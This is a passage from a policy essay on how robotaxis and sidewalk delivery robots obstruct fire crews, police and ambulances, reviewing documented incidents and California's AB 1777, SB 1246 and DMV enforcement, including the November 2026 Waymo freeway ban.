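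The stalled Waymos were only one cause of the jam. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that far more people drove to the event than expected, and that Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo in an email to the city's supervisors. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the board of supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Waymo has not said how many of its cars ran out of charge.

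The changes Waymo made after December would have done little for a car with an empty battery. Keeping cars with a low charge away from the event or parking the fleet before the crowds left would have helped. Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that manual overrides had reportedly also failed to work "as designed", so responders may have had trouble moving the cars themselves. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026), Waymo replied that it had supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

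Mandelman wants the state to consider banning Waymos during major events. Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 that restrictions might sometimes be a reasonable short-term solution, but not a permanent one, because hospital staff and night cleaners still have to get to work. That argument becomes stronger as more people depend on robotaxis, but it is weaker against closing a few streets for a few hours.

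### Geofencing directives

A geofencing directive closes a small area to robotaxis without shutting down the whole service. An emergency official sends the company an electronic message that identifies the area. The company marks those streets as closed in the maps its cars use, and the cars plan new routes. Goodall describes a "digital fence" of this kind that a car will not cross, whatever its sensors detect, so the car doesn't have to recognise tape or hoses.

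California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, made this a legal duty from 1 July 2026. Within two minutes of receiving the message, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The limit applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to get out. A car travelling at 20 mph can cover two-thirds of a mile in two minutes, so some may enter the area before the instruction reaches them.

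The best record of how such messages work comes from before the duty began, when San Francisco was sending companies "avoid the area" notices. On 20 December it sent two about the Grant Avenue fire, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. Twenty-one minutes after the first notice, dispatchers were still on hold about the car blocking the street. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Pat Rabbitt, then the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said a Waymo had encroached on a scene inside an avoidance area and a firefighter had to deal with it.

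If Waymo had met the two-minute limit that evening, its cars would have received the instruction by 5:34, two minutes before the first crew arrived. That could have kept a moving car out of Grant Avenue, but it would not have freed a car already waiting there in the same queue for a remote assistant.

At the March hearing, the fire and emergency management departments recommended connecting their notices directly to Waymo's software. KQED reported that Cooper would not commit to this. A direct connection would save time, but it would also let errors spread faster. If an official closed the wrong district, every Waymo car there would try to leave at once, which could cause a jam.

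Cars already inside the area are the hardest to deal with. If the map marks every street there as closed, a car may have no permitted way out and stop. The software needs to let cars use closed streets to leave the area but not to enter it. Even then, the shortest way out may run over a hose or past an armed suspect, and a car parked at the kerb might do less harm by staying where it is. Officials could prevent some of these problems by naming an exit route in the directive.

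Passengers also make it harder to clear an area. When a trip can't continue, Waymo's support staff contact the riders. The company tells riders to stay seated with their seat belts on, though they may use their own judgement about getting out. Staying seated is reasonable in a traffic jam but could be dangerous near a gas leak or a spreading fire. A passenger going to an address inside the closed area may have to get out at the edge, which is difficult for someone who can't walk far. During an evacuation, keeping every robotaxi out could also leave people inside without a ride they were counting on.

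Goodall mainly worries that closures will become too easy. Locking down a city has traditionally taken so many police officers that governments seldom try it, whereas sending an order to a few companies takes almost no effort. In Massachusetts, a city that imposes a curfew during civil disorder must give two hours' notice. A directive that keeps robotaxis away from a burning building restricts people far less than a curfew, and two hours' notice would make it useless. But the same kind of directive could clear cars from the streets around a protest, so the power needs limits on who can use it, how large an area they can close and how long the closure can last.

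## Delivery robots on pavements and crossings

An order that clears robotaxis from an area does not affect the delivery robots carrying meals along its pavements. Most are wheeled boxes less than 4 feet tall that weigh under 100 pounds empty and travel at 1 to 3.5 mph, according to *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, a guide from PBIC, an American information centre on walking and cycling. They cross roads at pedestrian crossings, where they can get in the way of fire engines and ambulances.

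A 100-pound robot at 3.5 mph has less than a two-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 25 mph, so it is very unlikely to kill anyone it bumps into. This makes the main argument for stopping when uncertain much weaker for a robot than for a robotaxi. But a robot can still trip a firefighter carrying someone out of a building.

Some newer robots are faster and also use the road. Serve Robotics, a Los Angeles company, has robots that can reach 11 mph (Caplin News, *‘It’s kind of adorable’*). In February 2026 its rival Coco launched a model that can use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 mph (Jones, 2026, *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). DoorDash's robot, Dot, travels on both roads and pavements. In November the company was testing it in rain and snow in Salt Lake City (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026, *Robot in your bike lane?*).

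The companies also split the driving between people and software differently. Sherwood News reported that Serve estimated its robots could handle over 80 per cent of their surroundings on their own, with remote staff ready to step in at a blocked path or construction zone. Coco relied on remote drivers with Xbox controllers, though its 2026 model drives itself. A bystander usually can't tell whether a person or software is driving a robot, which makes its mistakes hard to explain afterwards.

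### The fire engine in Hollywood

In mid-September 2025 a Serve robot was on a crossing in Hollywood when a fire engine approached with its lights and siren on. The robot had the right of way, but it hesitated in the middle of the road. The engine stopped completely for about five seconds before the robot moved out of the way, according to The Autopian's *Emergency Vehicles Should Be Equipped To Just Run Over Delivery Robots*, which describes a bystander's video.

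Tandon and colleagues, citing a report by the television station KTLA, treat the case as a failure to identify emergency responders. That is possible, but the video alone cannot establish it, because a robot that had recognised the engine but could not choose between going on and turning back would have looked much the same.

The software may have had very little time to respond. A robot halfway across a four-lane street is about 7 metres from either kerb, which takes about 4.5 seconds to cover at 3.5 mph. A fire engine at 40 mph covers 100 metres in about 5.6 seconds, so a robot that first detected the engine at that distance would have to start moving within roughly one second to reach the kerb in time. At 11 mph the robot would reach the kerb in only about 1.5 seconds, but it would also hit people harder in a collision.

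Neither The Autopian nor Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), which mentions the fire engine, includes a statement from Serve about who was controlling the robot. Serve has said elsewhere that trained supervisors oversee its robots at "safety-critical moments", so a person may have been watching the crossing or even steering, but this is a guess.

Serve did explain a collision within days of the Hollywood incident. On 12 September one of its robots kept getting in the way of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate on a mobility scooter, and then braked in front of him. The company said that software designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had instead made the robot impede him. It called the full stop the robot's "fail-safe state". If the robot in front of the fire engine stopped for a similar reason, its fail-safe state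 left it in the middle of a road.

### Under the police tape

The best-explained case is from September 2022, when Los Angeles police were responding to a report of a shooting at Hollywood High School that turned out to be a hoax. A Serve robot reached a street corner that officers had taped off. A television cameraman lifted the tape, and the robot went through and passed a group of officers, according to American Police Beat's *Food delivery robot drives through LAPD active crime scene in viral video* (2022).

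A remote worker made that decision, not the robot's software. Serve required a person to supervise its robots at every junction, and at any obstacle they could not quickly pass, dot.LA reported. The robot had stopped at the corner before the worker chose to continue. Serve said the worker thought someone was waving the robot through. William Gude, who filmed the incident, told Gizmodo that the robot had kept trying to get round the tape before the cameraman helped it. The accounts differ on what the robot did before it crossed, but both are consistent with a human decision to cross.

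The worker mistook a journalist for someone with authority over the scene, and a remote assistant for a robotaxi could make the same mistake. Close supervision therefore does not guarantee good judgement. Coco also attributed one robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter to a remote worker's decision, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

### A ladder, an ambulance and a stun grenade

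Richard Gorman, a battalion chief in Jersey City, New Jersey, wrote the most detailed account from a responder. His 1st Responder News article, *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*, describes a robot from Avride, which also runs robotaxis, entering the scene of a fire.

Firefighters were lowering a 35-foot ladder near electricity lines, and the officers in charge were looking up to make sure its tip stayed clear. A firefighter then pointed out a delivery robot on the ground. The officers stopped all movement while the robot made repeated three-point turns to find a way out. It could leave only after the crew had carried the ladder back to its truck and moved a hose off the pavement.

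The crew had put up caution tape at chest height, well above the robot's sensors. Avride's local logistics manager told the department that the robot would have recognised a traffic cone and stayed out. If so, putting a few cones on the pavement would be a simple precaution, though crews would have to remember to do it while fighting a fire. Gorman also warns that a robot at a crossing may not detect a fire engine until the engine has reached the crossing, because the robot's sensors are so near the ground.

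At about 10:15 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Los Angeles Fire Department ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco delivery robot at Fountain and Western avenues in Hollywood. Nobody was injured, but the department had to send a second ambulance to take the patient to hospital, according to CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported*. The first ambulance stayed for the investigation, according to 10News' *Ambulance on way to hospital collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood* (2026). The patient was not in a critical condition. Neither report says who was at fault or whether a person was steering the robot.

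Landymore's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two robots, which appeared to be Serve's, stopping beside police, firefighters and paramedics who were helping a distressed man in Hollywood in April. One backed away after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the responders wheeled the man away on a stretcher. Video of the incident does not show that either robot delayed his care. The man filming said police would have arrested him for standing so close.

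On 15 June 2026, DoorDash's delivery robot Dot entered a police SWAT operation in Chandler, Arizona. It stayed when officers repeatedly ordered it to turn round, and even when they set off a stun grenade. Police eventually had to ask DoorDash to send a technician, who took it away in a truck. DoorDash said that the robot had worked as designed by stopping and waiting while police managed the scene, but a robot waiting inside a police cordon is still in the way. Prada (2026), in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, concludes that it did not directly interfere with the operation, whereas KYMA's report is headlined *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026). The robot at least took up officers' attention during a possible weapons incident.

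These six cases over four years are too few to show how often robots obstruct responders. Four happened in Hollywood, and Gude's account, Film the Police LA, published the videos of two. Hollywood may have more obstructions than other districts because it has many robots, or it may just have more people filming them. None of the six is known to have harmed a patient, but a robot that holds up an ambulance for ten seconds on an empty street would probably never be recorded.

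### Moving a robot without a steering wheel

Responders can push most pavement robots aside, and two people could probably lift one that weighs 100 pounds. A robot should therefore be much easier to clear than a robotaxi, which needs its company's permission before anyone can drive it. Gorman advises crews to try a stop gesture, immobilise the robot if necessary, check its battery for hazards and move it out of the working area.

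Moving the robot was less simple in the recorded cases. In Jersey City, the crew moved its own ladder and hose instead. That may have been sensible, because the firefighters had never dealt with a delivery robot and did not know what it would do if they grabbed it. In Chandler, pushing the robot away would have meant walking up to it in an area where someone might have had a gun. A robot also has no seat or steering wheel, so an officer who can't push it has to wait for the company to steer it remotely or send someone.

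Remote help can be slow too. Gorman found that staff took time to investigate how and why a robot had got into trouble before they overrode its software. At a fire, they could move the robot first and investigate later.

The Autopian points out that if a fire engine tried to drive over a robot more than two feet tall, the robot could jam under the axle and stop the vehicle. It half-jokingly proposes fitting fire engines with a plastic version of the cowcatcher, the angled frame that pushed cattle off railway tracks. That would keep the engine moving, but it might throw a heavy robot at people on the pavement.

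Robots also create hazards that a stalled car usually doesn't. Gorman warns that a robot left near a burning building could overheat and its lithium battery could catch fire. A robot that rolls through after the fire is out could destroy burn patterns or footprints that investigators need.

### Finding the company

A responder who can't move a robot has to find out whose it is and reach someone who can control it. According to Kiwibot's *Emergency Response Plan for the Operations on Stevenson University Campus* (2023), which Maryland's transport department published, every robot displays an identification number and the company's telephone number and email address. The plan also includes a map of the robots' routes, which would show a fire crew where to expect them.

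Serve Robotics says its robots carry a customer service number in raised lettering and braille, but staff answer only during operating hours. For responders, the company has operations centres that can pause, reroute or disable a robot at any hour, Diaz explains in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)*. Serve briefs emergency services when it enters a city. An officer who missed the briefing may call the customer line, so printing the responders' number on the robot would help.

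Starship, another delivery robot company, invites people who find a stuck robot to help it or to contact customer services through the company's app or website. That is fine for a robot that has fallen off a kerb, but a web chat is impractical for a firefighter wearing gloves.

Even a clearly labelled robot can leave before anyone reads the label. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that an Avride robot appeared to drive away after a collision that injured a cyclist in Jersey City, until a bystander stopped it. A number large enough to read from across the street or on video would make a robot easier to trace.

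### Pedestrians in law

Kingson (2021) reported in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* that Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians. Gorman said that their small size and low speed also qualify them as pedestrians in New Jersey. He knew of no procedure for a collision between a delivery robot and a fire engine.

Pedestrian status gives a robot access to pavements and crossings, but responders also need the robot to get out of their way. California's vehicle code requires people on foot to go to the nearest kerb or other place of safety when an emergency vehicle approaches, and to stay there until it has passed. That would be a good rule for robots too. They could not stop on a crossing as a fail-safe, and a robot caught partway across would usually go on or turn back depending on which kerb was nearer.

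Chicago regulates delivery robots through a temporary programme that will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts. Coco started there in late 2024 and Serve in September 2025, and together they run about 100 robots, according to GRASP Lab. Landymore reported that the city has added a category for robots to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints, and that one ward banned them after residents voted overwhelmingly against them.

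An end date lets the council demand changes before it allows the companies to stay. The complaints could help it decide, but they come too late to help a crew that needs a pavement cleared. Several Coco robots blocked a pavement at the same time in September 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). Lifting a whole group out of a paramedic's way could take minutes, rather than the seconds it takes to lift one robot.

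The University of Pittsburgh suspended its trial of Starship's robots after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her in a kerb ramp, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. The robots apparently waited in the ramps before crossing the street. Paramedics use the same ramps for stretchers, so requiring robots to wait beside the ramps would help both paramedics and wheelchair users.

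Treating robots as pedestrians makes less sense once they drive in the road. A Coco robot travelling at 13 mph in a traffic lane can block a fire engine just as a robotaxi can, so it should have the same duty to pull over. States would do better to base this duty on where the robot is at the time. A single rule for all delivery robots will demand too much of slow ones on the pavement or too little of fast ones in traffic.

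## Setting rules, reporting and penalties

Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a robotaxi company that broke its rules. Either is a drastic response to a car that has blocked a fire engine for two minutes. When the department wanted Cruise to run fewer cars in 2023, it had to ask the company to agree. Regulations adopted on 28 April 2026 also let the department reduce a fleet, restrict where and when the cars drive, or require a person on board, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

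Regulators can also set standards for how the cars drive, limit how long companies take to respond, collect reports and impose fines. California now does all of these in some form, though its newest penalties do not start until July 2028.

### Performance standards

A performance standard specifies what a vehicle must achieve and lets the company decide how. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broad standard by requiring safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Careful drivers pull over for ambulances, so a regulator could treat repeated obstruction as a failure to meet the standard. But the standard does not specify how many seconds a car has to clear the lane, or what it should do at a street closed with tape.

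The United States has no equivalent yet. NHTSA said in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the announcement of its July letter, that it had begun work on performance standards that could meet the "strict objectivity requirements" of federal vehicle safety law. A test is objective in this sense if it gives the same result whoever runs it. That is fairly easy to arrange for brakes but harder for an emergency scene. A fixed layout of one fire engine and six cones is repeatable, but companies could train their software to pass it. Changing the layout each time would make the test more realistic, but a company that failed could complain that its competitors had an easier one.

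California relies on test mileage and documents instead. A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

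The mileage requirement is a weak test of how cars behave near emergencies. San Francisco's firefighters reported roughly one obstruction for every 55,000 driverless miles in 2023. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 40 per cent chance of driving the required 50,000 miles without a report, so a company could pass this stage with cars no better than the ones the city complained about.

A regulator could instead count encounters with emergency vehicles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars fail to give way less than once in 1,000 encounters, a company would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. Cruise counted about 800 encounters a day in San Francisco in 2023, so a fleet of that size could collect them in four days. The approach would work less well for armed standoffs or fallen wires, which are too rare to count in thousands. The regulator would also need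 a way to check the company's judgement of what counted as a failure.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers performance-based standards to detailed instructions. Its *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticised an early draft of Senator Dave Cortese's bill for adding "rigid, prescriptive rules" to reforms that were only just taking effect. This is a reasonable objection to a law that sets how many staff a company must employ, but a less persuasive reason to wait, because nobody has yet written a performance standard for emergencies that a regulator could enforce.

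### Limits on response time

From 1 July 2026, AB 1777, the California law that introduced geofencing directives, also requires a company to run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless vehicles are on public roads, and to have a person answer within 30 seconds. The same limit applies to the voice link in the car. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

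The DMV may not renew or reinstate a company's permit, or approve an expansion of its operating domain, unless the company certifies that it fully complies with the law. Driverless lorries weighing 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the voice link, manual override and certification requirements, but their companies must still run the telephone line and obey geofencing directives. The DMV allowed these lorries on California's roads in the same April regulations, and it can set separate rules for how they deal with responders.

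A 30-second limit is simple to measure and would have made a large difference in December 2025, when a San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call to Waymo. But the limit covers only the time to answer. In Dallas, Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda had already reached an assistant when the remote fix failed. AB 1777 requires the person who answers to have certain powers over the car but sets no deadline for using them, so a company could answer every call in ten seconds and still take five minutes to clear the road.

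Cortese's bill, SB 1246, passed the Assembly 65–11 and the Senate 28–7, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2028, it requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they identify in their own planning. They must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars.

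How well the capacity rule works depends on the company's planning. Waymo did not foresee how many cars would need help at once during the San Francisco power cut, and a company that made a similar mistake could buy too little capacity and still match its own estimate. The staffing rule is stricter because it applies whatever the company predicted. Its exception is fair to companies, which do not control the phone network, but it would apply in an emergency such as a major earthquake.

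The law also requires a company to send a local incident technician who has the authority and ability to drive or tow the car away. The company must do this immediately when it learns that a vehicle is stuck or blocking emergency access, or when an emergency official or 911 centre asks for a technician. If a shared fault stops many cars, the company must also tell local dispatchers where the cars are.

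SB 1246 sets no deadline for the technician to arrive. Instead, the DMV must publish guidelines on reasonable arrival times by 1 July 2028, taking into account the location, the traffic, the seriousness of the incident and the size of the local fleet. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Transportation had called a fixed maximum unreasonable because a company cannot control traffic, noting that Los Angeles drivers lost an average of 87 hours a year to congestion. That is a good argument against a single statewide limit, but a limit that varied by area would still be workable, because companies choose where to station their technicians and how many cars to run in each district.

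### What changed before SB 1246 became law

Many descriptions of SB 1246 are out of date because legislators removed several of its strictest requirements. The table compares the 18 May 2026 version with the law the governor signed.

| Subject | May draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | In the United States, with a California licence | No rule on location or licence |
| Remote drivers | In the United States, with a California licence | In the United States, with a licence valid for driving in California |
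| Number of remote staff | At least one for every five passenger vehicles | No ratio, but enough to respond immediately |
| Time to clear an obstruction | 5 minutes if the car could drive, 30 if it needed a technician or tow truck | No fixed limit |
| Manual override | A system in every commercial driverless vehicle | Remote staff must be able to release or move vehicles that have no manual controls |
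| Interfering with an emergency | $10,000, with no minimum duration | Up to $10,000 per vehicle after more than 30 minutes |

The change to remote staff matters most for Waymo. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that people who give "remote input" to vehicles must be in the United States to reduce communication delays, but the binding section covers only remote drivers. Waymo has said it never uses remote driving, so its assistants in the Philippines can apparently continue working. Tesla allows remote driving, but its staff are already in Texas and California. The rule will therefore change very little at either company, though it will prevent others from moving remote drivers abroad.

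Legislators had some evidence against a staffing ratio. The committee's staff cited research by Bogg and Birrell that found a person supervises automated vehicles best when watching about five. People could still perform well with up to nine for short periods, while those watching only three tended to interfere unnecessarily. But the people studied monitored vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants answer requests from the whole fleet. If all of the roughly 2,100 Waymos in San Francisco and Los Angeles were operating, a ratio of one to five would require 420 staff on duty, six times as many as Waymo had worldwide in February, and most would have little to do on an ordinary day.

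Dropping the ratio was probably sensible, since a company should be free to reduce requests by improving its software. SEIU, the union that sponsored the bill, also had an interest in rules that create jobs. But the union complained that companies had too few people available when their cars failed, and that was true during the December power cut. Requiring immediate responses addresses this problem more directly than a ratio would.

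The override provision also became narrower. The draft would have required a manual override on board every vehicle, including Zoox's robotaxis. If a car has no manual controls, the enacted version lets remote staff switch it off, move it as an official directs, or put it in neutral so that responders can push it. If none of this works, the company must immediately send a technician or tow truck. The DMV may not allow a company to deploy a vehicle that fails to comply. Relying on remote staff is a practical compromise when the car is on a flat street and has a working data connection. Without a connection, responders may have to wait for the tow truck.

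### Reporting and notices of noncompliance

Good reports let a regulator find problems before they cause serious harm and compare companies' performance. The DMV's April rules require data on stuck vehicles, system failures and miles driven. SB 1246 will add records of how quickly technicians arrive and how companies respond to emergencies, obstructions and officials' requests. Companies must send these records to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer.

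Those statistics should fill part of the gap in the public record. Committee staff reasonably complained that an earlier draft duplicated much of what the DMV already collected, but arrival times are new, and a fire chief would find them more useful than a count of hard braking. The figures could still mislead if companies record obstructions differently. A company that records one when its car detects a siren will look worse than a less careful company that waits until a responder calls.

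Since 1 July 2026, a peace officer who sees a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* requires the notice to give the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's licence plate. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can tell the car's remote staff that a notice is coming, which solves the problem of having no driver to ticket.

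AB 1777 attaches no fine to the notice. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which promoted the bill, argued that enough notices would help the DMV track the vehicles' safety and adjust permits when necessary. A human driver in California pays $490 for failing to yield, so 40 such fines would total only $19,600. A pattern of 40 failures should worry a company more than those fines because it could lose access to a city, but that threat is credible only if the DMV acts on the notices.

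Many obstructions will also go unrecorded under this system. A firefighter is not normally a peace officer, so an engine crew that meets a stalled robotaxi may have to find a police officer who saw what happened. Officers at a fire have more urgent work than writing notices. Some obstructions may also break no traffic law, for example when a car waits at a red light because its software doesn't recognise an officer's signal to drive through. The number of notices will therefore depend heavily on how many officers are watching and how much time they have.

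Waymo generally responds to calls for more enforcement by pointing to the oversight it already faces. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, spokesperson Julia Ilina said that its vehicles were subject to close, continuing oversight and that the company had designed its system to respect the rules of the road. When the DMV adopted its April rules, Waymo said it was reviewing them and appreciated the chance to contribute, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

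### Would the 30-minute threshold catch a real case?

SB 1246 creates two penalties. A court can impose up to $5,000 each time a company violates its duties to send technicians or notify local authorities of a fleetwide failure. It can impose up to $10,000 for each commercial driverless vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, counted from when an emergency official requests a technician. A city attorney or county counsel has to sue for the penalties, and the money goes to the city or county that brings the case.

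The Dallas explosion shows how the rules would work, although they do not apply in Texas. A Waymo stood across the road for about three and a half minutes while Banda tried to get past on his way to a building where three people died. The obstruction was far too short for the $10,000 penalty. The 30-minute period would not have started, because Banda asked the assistant to move the car and then offered to drive it, but did not ask for a technician. Under the May draft, a city could have sought $10,000 for the same obstruction if it had interfered with the emergency operation.

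A company must send a technician immediately once it knows that a car is obstructing emergency access, whether or not anyone asks. If Waymo had sent nobody while its assistant was talking to Banda, a city could have argued that it broke this duty and owed the $5,000 penalty. But the penalty would have been for not sending a technician, who could not have arrived in time anyway. A company that sent one immediately would not owe the penalty, even if its car still blocked the road for three minutes.

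Few of the other documented cases would clearly qualify for the larger penalty. The Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin moved within minutes, as did the cars outside San Francisco's fire stations in 2023. A Cruise car stood beside an engine at the Balboa Street fire for about 30 minutes, so that case would qualify only if the crew had requested a technician almost as soon as they arrived. The case of the ambulance that reached its patient 40 minutes late during the power cut is also doubtful, because city staff first called Waymo 14 minutes after the ambulance set out. That would have left less than half an hour of the delay unless the trip itself was long.

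The law lets officials request a technician by telephone or through the car's voice link, but it does not say whether a dispatcher who is on hold has already made the request. If not, a company that answered slowly would delay the start of its own 30-minute period. AB 1777's limit on how long companies can take to answer calls should make this rare, and a court could decide that a call to the emergency line counts as a request.

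A threshold designed for towing a broken-down car is a poor measure of harm to someone in cardiac arrest, whose chance of survival falls with every minute. It does give a technician a realistic chance to cross a city, and it spares companies a lawsuit over every brief stop. Courts must also consider how serious the violation was and whether it was repeated, and they may take into account circumstances beyond the company's control.

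A penalty that rose with the length of the delay would fit the harm better. Suppose a company owed nothing for the first two minutes after a responder contacted it, and $1,000 for each minute after that. The Dallas obstruction would have cost the company at most $1,500, and a 40-minute obstruction would cost $38,000. The law would need to exempt a car that stays still because someone may be underneath it, or the company would have a financial reason to move it too soon. It would also need to allow time for a reasonable identity check when a stranger asks to drive a car with a passenger inside.

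### Can a fine change a company's behaviour?

Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026. If each ride brought in $20, an illustrative figure, the maximum $10,000 penalty would equal the revenue from 500 rides, or about 14 minutes of service. A city might also spend more on a lawsuit than it could recover, particularly if the case involved a single car.

The fines are more usefully compared with the cost of prevention. Keeping one extra technician on duty around the clock would cost about $350,000 a year at $40 an hour. A company that cared only about the penalties would add the technician only if it expected this to prevent at least 35 maximum fines a year. Because so few obstructions last over 30 minutes, paying the fines would cost it less.

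Koopman and Widen hold that a safe vehicle must respect certain constraints. A small fine also weakens those constraints, because the company can treat it as the price of breaking them. It could in effect pay $10,000 to leave an ambulance blocked for 31 minutes, which nobody would accept from a human driver.

Besides costing a company money, a lawsuit can force it to hand over recordings and internal records that it would otherwise keep confidential, and a judgment gives the DMV a reason to review its permit. Companies also care about their reputation in cities where they want to expand. Even small fines are therefore likely to have some effect, but regulators should not rely on them to make a company hire enough people.

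ABC7 San Francisco reported in July 2026 that the city might soon fine companies whose vehicles impede an emergency response. SB 1246 does not by itself block such fines, because it leaves cities free to use their "other enforcement authorities". But California mostly reserves traffic law to the state, so a company could challenge a local fine.

### Limits on the size of a fleet

A fleet cap limits how many cars can get in the way, even if nobody knows why they block responders. It is especially useful against a fault that stops every car at once. A cap also gives regulators time, because they can let the fleet grow in steps and check its record before each one, as San Francisco asked the state to do in 2023.

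The DMV can now cap a company's fleet size without the company's consent when public safety requires it. The cap can apply to only part of the operating domain, so the DMV could reduce the number of cars around a hospital without restricting the rest of the city. A district with narrow streets and a busy fire station may need a much lower limit than a suburb with the same population.

The main objection to a cap is that it doesn't improve the cars themselves. A company with 100 bad cars may obstruct responders more often than a competitor with 1,000 good ones, so a uniform cap would punish the wrong company. Fewer robotaxis also means longer waits for passengers, some of whom will travel with human drivers instead. If Waymo's cars cause far fewer serious crashes, as its figures indicate, a tight cap that lasted for years could lead to more deaths than it prevented. A cap is therefore easiest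 to justify when it is temporary and the company knows what it must show to have it lifted.

### The November freeway order

On 11 November 2026 the DMV used one of its new restrictions to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. The next day an officer had to swerve in front of a Waymo car that tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

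The department's main reason was the danger to construction workers. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited "recurring incursions" into active work zones. The attempt to pass the highway patrol contributed to the decision, but the order was not about blocked ambulances. The order is still the clearest recent example of what a suspension can do that a fine cannot.

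The order removed the hazard within six days of the first incident. A fine would have left the cars on the freeway, and construction workers at risk, while lawyers argued over what had happened. The order also put the burden of proof on Waymo, which must show that it has fixed the problem before it can resume. In a lawsuit over a fine, the city would have to prove that the company broke the law. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

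Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there was no collision in the Highway 101 incident, and called the episodes "largely isolated". That description is hard to accept, because the company had already stopped freeway trips in May after similar incidents, and its June recall filing described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. After it resumed the service, its cars drove into another closure. A regulator that accepts a software update as proof of a fix may have to suspend the same service again.

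This time Waymo must show that its cars can handle emergency scenes and other complex road conditions as well as construction, according to Paoletto. So the DMV can use a suspension over one hazard to demand evidence about a related one. If the tests include officers directing traffic and fire engines parked across lanes, the improvements should also help on city streets.

The restriction makes journeys longer for passengers. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* explained that Waymo's cars took routes that avoided highways during the earlier pause. The same trips on city streets take the cars past more fire stations, hospitals and ambulances, so a freeway ban could slightly increase obstructions. Waymo may continue to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which lets it collect the evidence the department wants without relying on the software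 alone.

A complete suspension would be much harder to justify for a single blocked ambulance, and Waymo kept its permits after the December power cut. A regulator that can impose only the most severe penalty may end up doing nothing. A restriction on one type of road, one district or one time of day is easier to impose quickly because it harms the public less if the regulator is wrong.

### Who decides when a suspension ends

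In California, two agencies have to agree before a suspended company can carry passengers again. If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company automatically loses its authority from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The commission's earlier decisions were inconsistent about how to restore that authority.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal by Commissioner Matthew Baker dated 4 September, would let the commission's staff restore a company's authority. The company would have to show that it had resolved the original problem and that the DMV had reinstated its permit. Staff could refer a case to the commissioners if it raised a new policy question or an important factual dispute. Waymo had asked for staff to have this power. San Francisco's transport agencies generally wanted the commissioners to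 decide, and SEIU wanted approval from local agencies and a chance for the public to comment.

Letting staff decide would save weeks in a simple case, such as a suspension over missing paperwork. But a suspension for obstructing responders is rarely simple, because the company and the fire department may disagree about whether the problem is over. The proposal would allow staff to refer such a dispute to the commissioners but would not require it. Requiring staff to consult the affected fire departments before deciding would add little delay and could reveal problems that do not appear in the company's data.

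The proposal would have legal effect only if the commissioners approved it, which they could do on 8 October at the earliest. It also covers exemptions, airport trips, vehicles without manual controls, and public information about where and when companies operate. It does not address limits on obstruction, although San Francisco had asked the commission after the power cut to make emergency plans compulsory. The wider proceeding remains open.

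### Texas, and cities without a vote

Texas moved from very light regulation to state licensing in 2026. Since the end of May, a company that carries passengers without a human driver has needed state authorisation and a plan for emergency responders. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation, which lets it stop a dangerous service. Licensing also gives companies one set of requirements across Texas.

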